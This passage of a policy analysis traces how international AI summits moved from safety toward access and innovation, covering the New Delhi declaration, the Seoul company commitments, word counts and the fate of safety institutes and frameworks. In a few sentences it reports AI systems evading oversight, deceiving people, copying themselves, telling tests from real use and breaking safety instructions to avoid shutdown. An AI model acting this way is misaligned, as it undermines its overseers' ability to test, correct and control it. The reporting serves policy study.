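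Ravindran was in the best position to observe this. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a Carnegie India podcast, he says that the co-chairs from Brazil and Japan agreed with him from the start that regulation should not stifle the spread of AI. The group argued about wording and mechanisms but never about substance. No companies took part, although Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea of a commons when they heard of it. He doesn't explain why the name changed.

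He rejects the charge that India sidelined safety and says more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with such matters. But his category also includes access and cross-border collaboration, which would cover a large part of any development conference. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much time anyone spent on dangerous models.

### What the Americans wanted

Kratsios (2026) stated the US position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the summits' progression from safety to action to impact, though he suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. He described climate and equity as "risk-focused obsessions" that give bureaucrats an excuse for central control. In his view, a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects incumbents and shuts out developing countries. French officials had made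 a similar argument, but it is more surprising coming from the United States, where the incumbents are based.

The American objections to the Paris statement had been public for a year, and India had co-chaired that summit, so any competent Indian drafter would have known which words to avoid. Kratsios's speech can't have shaped the Delhi text, because he spoke after it was settled.

The headings of the declaration fit this explanation well. They closely follow the names of the working groups, but "Safe" became "Secure" and "Inclusion" became "Access". The Trump administration had objected to "inclusive" in Paris and removed "safety" from the name of its own AI institute in June 2025. DGA Group points out that inclusivity was a central theme of Prime Minister Modi's speech, yet the word isn't in the declaration.

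The inclusion group produced an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which 20 countries and UNICEF endorsed. The Delhi declaration does not name the alliance. It takes note only of "a voluntary and collaborative platform" for sharing knowledge about AI and social empowerment. This is presumably the same project, and its full name would have brought the awkward word "inclusion" back into the text.

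India was willing to use these words where it didn't need 90 signatures. The list of summit outcomes on IndiaAI's website includes the Alliance under its full name and documents titled "AI and Climate" and "AI and Child Safety". Kratsios also supports protecting children, so the last title is weaker evidence than the other two. Still, the list makes it hard to believe that Indian officials themselves disliked all of these words.

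None of this proves that an American official asked for the changes. India may have made them in advance to avoid an argument. Washington also did not avoid the word "safe" everywhere, since Brookings cites federal guidance from April 2025 that told American agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The new name did not win American support for the commons itself, if that was its purpose.

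The heading "Secure" may also have been meant to satisfy Britain, whose government had complained in Paris about the lack of national security content. Britain, like the United States, would have welcomed a heading about security. The paragraph under it has so little content that Britain probably gained little beyond the heading, but it still signed the declaration.

### The American offer

The American delegation had come to New Delhi to sell technology. It included senior officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. Kratsios told governments that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that they should adopt the best available components now, "while your national champions work to develop their own". American companies would build the infrastructure and the customer would own it.

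The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists what the United States offered besides the National Champions Initiative. A new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help deploy AI applications in public services. The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI, and the Export-Import Bank and other American agencies would provide finance.

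This programme suits a declaration about access. When governments endorse "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", they endorse what American chipmakers and cloud companies would like to supply, with American loans. An Egyptian or Kenyan official could sign the same sentence because they wanted cheaper computing power. Washington therefore lost nothing by supporting the access agenda, provided that nobody attached obligations to it. Brookings interprets the American signature as a sign that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing international rules.

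### A text for Washington, Beijing and Moscow

Vaishnaw's remark about numbers is the best evidence that India wanted breadth for its own sake. Ravindran's account from inside the process supports this. He says almost none of the 22 countries that endorsed the guidance note on AI governance would have supported a prescriptive one. The note lists the issues a national policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Anda Bologa, who writes for CEPA, a Washington think tank, also thinks the broad endorsement was deliberate, since the declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

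The effort to attract many signatories explains why the declaration uses "voluntary" so often and why it includes a clause about "respecting national sovereignty", which the United States, China and Russia could all welcome. China wanted more international governance of AI and the United States wanted none, so they could both sign only a text that barely addressed the subject. IAPS found that much of the language came from past UN resolutions, which most governments had already accepted.

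The breadth of support for the declaration doesn't alone explain why it omits "safety" and "risk". If India removed "safety" to gain a signature, it was most likely that of the United States. Of the United States, China and Russia, only the United States had a public record of objecting to this kind of language. China and India had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to safety and risk many times, and the Paris statement. Russia was not at Bletchley, but no known Russian statement suggests that it objected to the word "safety".

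### India's preference for light rules

India had its own reasons to accept a declaration without safety language. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) describes India's approach as putting innovation first, relying on self-regulation and voluntary disclosures, and subsidising computing power. Ravindran also led the committee that drafted India's governance guidelines, and he says the working group's first paper borrowed principles from those guidelines, which are as much about helping companies and agencies use AI as about regulating them. Radhakrishnan places India closer to the United States than to the EU, because it emphasises opportunity over risk and doesn't promote binding rules.

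The connection between India's domestic policy and the summit's guidance note is therefore documented, but attributing the absence of "safety" in the declaration to that policy is an inference. The closest support comes from Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India, who writes that India remained committed to safety discussions "despite not pushing for its inclusion" in the declaration. He gives no source, but his claim fits the rest of the evidence. India doesn't seem to have fought to keep the word, though it may not have wanted to remove it.

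The wish to keep rules light for Indian AI companies explains the omission less well than it first appears to. A non-binding sentence about severe risks would have placed no burden on Sarvam, since its models were well behind the frontier. The Indian government is also willing to regulate when a harm worries it. On 10 February, the day the EU circulated the draft, India announced deepfake rules that give companies as little as three hours to take material down.

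### The development argument

The case for an access agenda is strongest in places where AI would provide a service that people now lack. Ravindran argues that rich countries can begin with existential risk because they don't depend on AI for basic services. In much of the developing world, AI could improve health care, schooling and the work of government offices. He thinks a tiny chance of human extinction is the wrong place to start the conversation there. Many researchers would dispute that the chance is tiny, but his point about priorities doesn't depend on the number.

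Carnegie India also argues that if a few companies and governments control the chips, data and models, other countries will receive systems built for someone else, which may work badly in their languages or cost too much. It adds that rules written only by the leading countries could make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Brookings likewise finds that fear of exclusion helped move the summits from safety toward wider use.

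Another obstacle, according to Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, is that useful projects often stop at the pilot stage and other countries never hear of them. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help by recording what each project cost, who ran it and what it achieved. One entry is Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. It needs few resources and suits courts with a common-law tradition, and African courts are now trying it out. Mittal and Singh want the collection to include failures too, which would make it more useful to a ministry deciding what to buy.

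These are good reasons to spend most of a summit on access, and governments including those of Egypt and Indonesia co-chaired the working groups. But the reasons don't justify leaving out risk altogether. Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and a country that delivers public services through software has more to lose when the software fails.

Ravindran had become more worried about frontier models by June, after new systems showed that they could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own. He said India would have to rely on someone else's frontier model to defend itself, because its own developers had concentrated on other uses. He thought India should try to join the two countries that control the most capable models, and use access to its large market as leverage in the meantime. Fixing the software would require attention to risk,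 which the declaration lacks, as well as the access it favours.

The documents support three explanations for the omission: India's preference for voluntary rules, its wish for as many signatures as possible, and the demand for access. American influence is an inference, but it is the only explanation that accounts for both altered headings. If it is correct, India's industrial ambitions also played an indirect part, because India depended on American chips for its own models and so had good reason not to quarrel with Washington over the wording.

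## Do hosts with national champions run different summits from hosts without them?

If a host's AI companies drive its summit's agenda, hosts with stronger national champions should run summits that give less attention to safety, and each change of agenda should start with the host's own decisions. The claim would fail if a country with strong AI companies had held a summit with a lot of safety work, if a host without such companies had dropped safety, or if the pressure for change had come mainly from abroad.

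France and India fit the claim fairly well, but people who make it are usually thinking of the Paris and New Delhi summits, so Britain and South Korea are better tests.

| | United Kingdom, 2023 | South Korea, 2024 | France, 2025 | India, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model builders | Google DeepMind | Naver, Samsung, LG | Mistral | Sarvam, BharatGen |
| State support | £100 million for "sovereign capabilities", soon redirected to safety | no national model competition until 2025 | state bank's stake, a military contract, publicity | free computing power, public contracts, publicity |
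| Theme | safety of frontier AI | safety, innovation and inclusivity | five themes, with safety under "trust" | seven working groups, one on safe and trusted AI |
| Severe risks in the closing text | yes, at length | briefly in the leaders' text, at length in the ministers' | no | no |
| Main safety results | safety institute, scientific report, testing agreement | company commitments, cooperation between institutes, work on risk thresholds | a cyber-crisis exercise | Trusted AI Commons, pledge on testing in more languages |

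The French column leaves out a proposed World AI Organization, which doesn't fit the claim. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists it among three initiatives that Anne Bouverot wanted to launch at the summit, all from the report of the commission she co-chaired. The organization would define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The other two initiatives were a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Mensch and O of Mistral sat on the commission, so a French champion's leaders had put their names to a report that proposed binding international standards. The Paris statement kept a platform for public-interest AI but mentioned neither the organization nor the standards.

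### Britain's other kind of national advantage

DeepMind, Britain's best-known model builder, started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. If a lab counts as British because its researchers work in London, Britain had the most capable model builder of the four hosts and ran the summit most concerned with safety, which counts against the claim. If nationality depends on ownership, Britain had no champion in language models, and its summit fits the claim. The second definition is more sensible, because the British government could not direct DeepMind's models or expect its profits. But Britain's value as a test still depends on which definition is used.

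At the start of 2023, the government was not planning a safety summit. In a white paper that March, it promised to make the country an "AI superpower" and called it premature to regulate large language models. It then announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to "ensure sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation ..." (quoted in Ritchie and colleagues). India described its own programme in similar terms a year later.

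In May, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, discussed how severe the risk to human existence might be, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned against the race to build artificial general intelligence, to lead it. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, so money the government had first announced for sovereign AI went into testing other countries' models.

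Sunak was open about the national interest in this, saying he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Ritchie and colleagues write that Britain did not expect to match the United States or China in building models. But it could afford to lead in testing them. The £100 million was more than four times what Sarvam's computing power later cost India, and much more than the EU or the United States gave their equivalent bodies.

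So Britain had an industrial reason for its agenda too. It wanted researchers, institutes and company offices in London, and a summit on safety advertised what the country had to offer. A host's ambition can evidently increase or reduce attention to safety, depending on what the host is good at.

The meeting in May 2023 also gives some support to the French suspicion that talk of extreme risk suits the market leaders, because three of them had pressed for the summit. The outcome was not entirely comfortable for them, since according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing. But Sunak had said days earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate, so the responsibility was moral.

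Even the testing was slow to start. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the institute that access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the arrangement more favourably and said his company gave access when the tests were due. Bletchley produced more on safety than any later summit except Seoul, but it placed few enforceable requirements on the companies.

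### South Korea, the hardest case

South Korea, unlike Britain, had strong domestic AI companies when it hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, trains its own large language models, and so do Samsung and LG. Samsung is also one of the world's largest chipmakers. If strong domestic companies push safety off the agenda, that effect should have appeared in Seoul.

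South Korea dropped "safety" from the name of the Seoul summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the programme alongside safety. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that governments would discuss how to spur innovation as well as safety.

Parts of the ministers' statement, which the Australian Government reproduces, also suit Korean industry. In the section on innovation, the ministers promise to support "AI industry ecosystems" and the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. Under sustainability, they encourage companies to use "low-power AI chips". Most countries would like AI to use less electricity, but Korea is one of the few with a company that could sell such chips. The reference to open models in the Paris statement was similarly a sensible aim that suited a company from the host country.

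Safety remained on the agenda. The same ministers described loss of control more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley, listing ways a model might evade human oversight, including by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The day before, their leaders had agreed on a statement about the science of AI safety, in which they planned a network of institutes to share information on models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and develop tests together. South Korea's science minister said the country would open its own institute that year.

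The strict version of the claim therefore fails in Seoul. A defender could fairly answer that South Korea had a co-host, Britain, and that six months was too short to design a new event. Britain's technology department told Computer Weekly that the company commitments showed Britain was still driving the subject forward, and according to Velasco and colleagues the summit kept Bletchley's format. But if a co-host and an inherited format can outweigh a country's champions, the champions have less influence than the claim supposes.

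Another answer is that Korean companies needed the summit less. Naver and Samsung were large, profitable businesses long before chatbots, while Mistral and Sarvam were start-ups looking for money and customers. The Korean government's competition to build national AI models, which included a team from Naver, began only in 2025. A champion's influence on its government's summit may depend on how badly the company needs the state's help, so a young company with little revenue would have more influence than a rich one. This explanation would fit all four hosts, but it was made after the fact, and four cases are too few to test it.

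### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, nine of them American, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, and Sunil Abraham's website puts the number at 20.

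AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, has the full text. The central promise is to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the summit in France. In it, a company has to do the following:

- Set thresholds, meaning the level at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It should consult outsiders such as its home government, explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples.
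- Assess its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and keep track of how close each one is to a threshold.
- Say how it will keep the risk below the threshold, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by guarding unreleased weights against theft.
- Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If it can't bring the risk back down, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

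The companies also promised to give staff responsibility for meeting these commitments, along with enough resources to do so, and to report publicly on their progress. They may withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A separate list covers what was good practice at the time, such as paying attention to insider threats, encouraging outsiders to report flaws and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

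A promise not to build a product is unusual in any industry. Its weakness is that each company sets its own threshold for what is intolerable, without needing anyone else's approval, and may later revise its approach if it publicly explains why.

Ritchie and colleagues trace much of the substance to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The governments persuaded a wider group to accept a practice these labs had started, which was worth doing but easier than inventing the practice themselves.

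The commitments also required little of most national champions. They apply only to frontier AI, defined in the text as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Mistral and Naver were building capable models in 2024, but they were behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Such a company could sign alongside the leaders while having few, perhaps no, models that the commitments covered. This helps explain how South Korea could promote both its companies and safety in the same week. It also weakens the idea that France had to drop the subject to protect Mistral, which had already signed.

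The role of the home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, might cause more trouble. A government that owns part of a company or relies on it for sovereign AI would be advising it on when to stop. No such conflict is known, but the four hosts would be in very different positions. Britain would have little money at stake, while India might own shares.

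### Counting the words

The closing texts are short enough to count word uses by hand. The copies come from the UK government for Bletchley, the Australian Government for Seoul, the Prime Minister of Canada for Paris and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). For Seoul, the count covers only the nine paragraphs the leaders agreed, without the annex or the ministers' statement. The counts leave out titles and lists of signatories but include words in names such as "AI Safety Summit". "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", while "safeguard" and "innovative" don't count. The rate in brackets is uses per 1,000 words.

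| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,135 | 680 | 795 | 915 |
| safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| innovation | 2 (1.8) | 3 (4.4) | 3 (3.8) | 4 (4.4) |
| growth | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 2 (2.2) |
| sovereignty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.1) |

The leaders in Seoul used "safe" and "safety" at a higher rate than the governments at Bletchley had, but this slightly overstates their attention to safety. Five of the 12 uses are in a slogan, either "safety, innovation and inclusivity" or "safe, innovative and inclusive", and four more are in the names of documents and events. "Risk" is harder to use as filler, and its rate fell by almost two-thirds. But the ministers used it more than 20 times in their longer text the next day, so the Koreans and the British had mostly moved the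 detail there.

The rate of the word "innovation" more than doubled between the Bletchley and Seoul texts and has hardly changed since. The rate of "safety" fell sharply later, in the Paris text, with no rise in "innovation". If promoting industry had pushed safety out, the two changes should have happened at the same summit.

The counts are small, and a single use of a word adds about 1.5 per thousand words in a text as short as the Seoul declaration, so the differences in "innovation" between the last three summits aren't meaningful. The New Delhi count also includes section headings, which the other three texts don't have. Without the headings, "innovation" falls to three uses and "growth" to one. Only "safety" and "risk" show trends that would remain if a few words were changed.

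A count on Sunil Abraham's website shows a much steeper fall. It gives 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, six for Paris and none for New Delhi. The last two figures match the table, but the first two are too high for the declarations alone. The Seoul figures, 38 for safety and 26 for risk, seem to include the annex and the companies' commitments, along with titles. The Bletchley figures presumably include other documents too, such as the chair's summary that the UK Government published alongside the declaration. The site reports that safety references fell by 84.2% from Seoul to Paris, but the fall is about 57% for the declarations alone, adjusted for length.

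Abraham's table also shows no words beginning with "open" in the New Delhi text, although that text's section on economic growth recommends "open-source AI applications". The missed word matters mainly because the same page as the table describes openness as a theme that ran through to New Delhi.

### Four summits and at least five causes

Several other things changed between Bletchley and New Delhi besides the strength of the hosts' champions.

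| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| US president | Biden | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| Endorsers of the main text | 29, including the EU | 11, including the EU | about 60 | about 90 |
| Income level of host | high | high | high | lower-middle |
| Host's champion | none, or foreign-owned | established companies | start-up the president favoured | start-up the state selected |
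| "Safe" and "safety" per 1,000 words | 13.2 | 17.6 | 7.5 | 0 |

The two summits with the most safety language took place under Biden and the two with the least under Trump. They were also the two earliest and the two smallest. A table like this can't separate those explanations. In algebraic terms, suppose that safety content depends on the champion, the date, the US administration, the number of endorsers and the host's income, each with its own weight, plus a constant:

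S = a + b₁(champion) + b₂(date) + b₃(administration) + b₄(endorsers) + b₅(income)

The four summits give four equations for six unknown weights, so infinitely many sets of weights fit all four summits exactly, including some that give champions a weight of zero. The summits also aren't independent. Britain co-hosted the second, India co-chaired the third, and each later host began with the texts of the earlier summits.

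More can be learned from the order of events and from looking at one country at different times.

Income is a poor explanation for what India left out, though it may have influenced what India wanted to add. It can't explain the Paris summit, because France is rich. Poorer governments also don't avoid the subject in general, since several endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul.

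Summit texts become weaker when more participants have to agree on them. This probably explains more about the New Delhi text, for which India was collecting signatures, than about the Paris text, since 27 countries had already accepted language on severe risks in Seoul.

The US administration didn't start the change, because France had chosen its direction before the 2024 US election. The American position does more to explain the New Delhi summit, where the word "safety" disappeared late in the drafting, than anything about Sarvam does.

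Britain offers the best evidence that a summit's date may have mattered, because it hosted no further summit alone and still changed in much the same way as the summits did. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. It had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they suggest that fear of losing American investment may be one reason. Ministers asked Matt Clifford, who had led preparations for Bletchley, to write a plan for AI opportunities, and he proposed more computing infrastructure and wider use of AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) treats the renaming of Britain's safety institute as part of a broader turn towards innovation, along with the EU's retreat from its planned AI Liability Directive.

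Britain had no national champion like Mistral to protect in 2025, but it still moved from safety towards growth. The change to a Labour government complicates the comparison, but Labour had been the party asking for stricter rules. This suggests that much of the same shift at the summits would have happened under almost any host.

Company leaders changed their tone over the same years. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence, for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Such language generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, though the executives also came to differ more from one another. This is a narrow sample of prominent people, but it does show that the optimism in Paris had a source outside the French government.

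A summit's date partly reflects other causes, including the spread of national AI programmes. More governments wanted their own models in 2026 than in 2023, partly because the technology had become more useful and partly because other governments wanted them. A statistical test that attributed all the differences between summits to their dates would therefore understate the influence of champions. That influence looks strongest in what France and India added to their summit programmes and in whom they put on stage. It looks weaker, though probably not absent, in the disappearance of safety from the agenda.

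### France as host again

France presided over the G7 in 2026 and put AI on the agenda for the last day of the leaders' meeting in Evian in June. France had the same president as during the Paris summit, and Mistral had become larger and more important to his plans. If having a national champion leads a host to push safety aside, France should have done so at Evian.

ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) gives the theme of the working lunch as "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". The guests included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six smaller labs also attended: Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of Britain. With the American companies, every G7 member had at least one lab represented.

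The smaller labs had come to do business. Cohere had bought Germany's Aleph Alpha earlier in the year, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said he wanted to extend Cohere's "sovereign AI" partnerships to all the G7 countries. Macron's government was already making civil servants replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service.

Everyone had a stronger reason to talk about dependence because the US government had barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the week before, on unspecified national security grounds. Anthropic could comply only by suspending access for all its customers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to Evian that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and that sovereignty required unhindered access to AI. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders ended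 by promising closer ties on AI and discussing a scheme for "trusted partners".

Evian promoted national AI companies more openly than Bletchley or Seoul, but "safe" was still the first adjective in the French theme. The theme was about "deployment", so Evian was not a return to Bletchley's approach. France also had less freedom as G7 host than Macron had in Paris, because the G7 has fixed members and its own tradition on AI. Still, the French government had more invested in Mistral than it did at the Paris summit sixteen months earlier, when Mistral was smaller and the government put safety under "trust". It chose a theme that mentioned safety after events had made the most advanced models look like a security matter to Washington as well.

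## What has the change of agenda meant for cooperation on AI safety?

The Bletchley and Seoul summits left later hosts a scientific report, a planned network of testing institutes, unfinished work on risk thresholds and a set of company promises. By late 2026 the report and the network were still running, mostly without the summits' help, but the work on thresholds had produced no visible result. Most of the companies had published the safety frameworks they promised, though the leading ones had since weakened theirs. Legislators had begun to carry out the checks on companies that the Paris summit left out.

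### The scientific report

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit opened. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, including China, France and India. The United States did not, although many of the writers work at American universities. Britain's AI Security Institute still supplies part of the secretariat.

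For the new edition, Bengio's team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage and kept to risks that arise in the most capable systems, partly to avoid overlap with a new UN panel. This brought the report closer to the Bletchley agenda as the summits were moving away from it. The report also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

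Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, wrote one of the forewords. In it he called safety and security "critical priorities" and pointed to "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides in advance what protection it will add if a model reaches a certain ability. Later that month he was collecting signatures for a declaration that didn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". The two texts probably differ because he could write the foreword without anyone else's agreement.

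### The network of institutes

In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco to found a network. The members said in their mission statement that they were building on what leaders had agreed in Seoul (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). NIST, the American standards agency, presented the meeting as a step toward the Paris summit and announced the findings of a first joint testing exercise.

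A year later the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. But Britain and the United States had both already taken "safety" out of the names of their own institutes, and members who wanted to keep the United States in the network had reason to do the same. The New Delhi summit is an unlikely cause, because Indian officials were still advertising an AI Safety Commons on 9 December 2025, the day the British government announced the new name.

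The work continued under the new name. Members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and keep results comparable. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by individual institutes. In its paper, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. The members' next subject is AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

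All ten founding members were still there in 2026, including the United States. China and India have never belonged.

### The thresholds

The ministers in Seoul wanted proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready for discussion before the Paris summit, and the UK government called this the first agreement of its kind. No government appears to have published any proposals. A month after Paris, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote that there was still no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. METR was writing about company policies, so this doesn't show whether officials had tried and failed or never started.

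The change of agenda did the most traceable damage to efforts to decide how much AI risk is too much. The report's writers and the network's laboratories can keep working between summits. The decision on risk needs ministers, who had tied it to a summit whose host left it off the agenda.

### What the companies published

Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a safety framework. The table follows the undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

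| Published a safety framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise, and these must include IBM and Samsung. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework.

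Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit led to at most nine new ones. That is still a good result for a voluntary pledge, and the Paris deadline probably helped.

The companies were due to report on their safety frameworks in Paris, but Mistral, France's national champion, had none to present. A session on these frameworks would have drawn attention to that. No known document shows that the organisers considered this, and they had plenty of other reasons to leave the subject out.

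*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria can't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the question the governments had set themselves in Seoul.

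The scores measure what a company has promised in writing, and it may do more or less than that. Still, Stelling and colleagues found that some promises had become weaker from one version of a document to the next without a clear reason.

By the summer of 2026, companies had also weakened their main promise, which was not to build or release a model whose risks they couldn't control. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. The seven outside experts who graded the companies ranked Mistral last of nine and noted that it still hadn't published a framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, hadn't published one either.

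Competition explains these retreats better than anything that happened at a summit. But the Paris summit was the obvious place to ask the companies about their promises, and in New Delhi several companies signed new ones on other subjects.

Some of the checking of companies' safety frameworks has moved into law. Stelling and colleagues note that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed the code. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. It isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is hard to violate, so the law gives companies some reason to keep theirs vague.

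### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The United Nations now has two bodies for AI. Both grew out of its 2024 Global Digital Compact, so they were planned before the Paris summit, not in response to it.

The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint an AI panel of 40 scientists and other experts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it. The American delegate called the panel and a related body an overreach of the UN's mandate. China supported the panel but wanted it to treat as a core issue capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment.

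Yoshua Bengio chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. All its members serve in a personal capacity. They include Balaraman Ravindran, who led the safety working group for the New Delhi summit, and two people each from China and the United States.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, contains the panel's first findings. It says that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also says that there are no reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. The report also covers jobs, children, health and farming. Panel members needed only broad agreement among themselves, and governments did not have to approve the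 text. A full report is due in 2027.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* is a transcript of nearly three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, did not include frontier systems in their list of four areas where views were converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four as the promise of AI for development, the gaps between countries, human rights (children's in particular) and the need to cooperate.

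In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) find that the Dialogue welcomed poorer countries, with more than half the written submissions coming from Asia and Africa, but has no power to turn its discussions into obligations. They think it avoided asking which companies and governments cause the harms it discussed, and they consider the absence of the United States impossible to ignore. The next session is in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit.

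### The case that the change did harm

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" as it ended. CSIS reports "extreme disappointment" among civil society groups that had liked the Bletchley summit, citing the Future of Life Institute.

Critics of the change argue mostly that attention is scarce, since heads of government give AI only a day or two a year. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh points out in his RUSI commentary that the UN, the OECD and the G20 were already discussing AI's wider effects on society, and that Bletchley covered what they had left out. On this view, France's wider agenda duplicated work going on elsewhere and dropped work that no other forum was doing at that level. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published before the summit by the Oxford think tank GovAI, made the related point that these meetings already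 brought leading developers and governments together, which may have saved years compared with building an institution from nothing.

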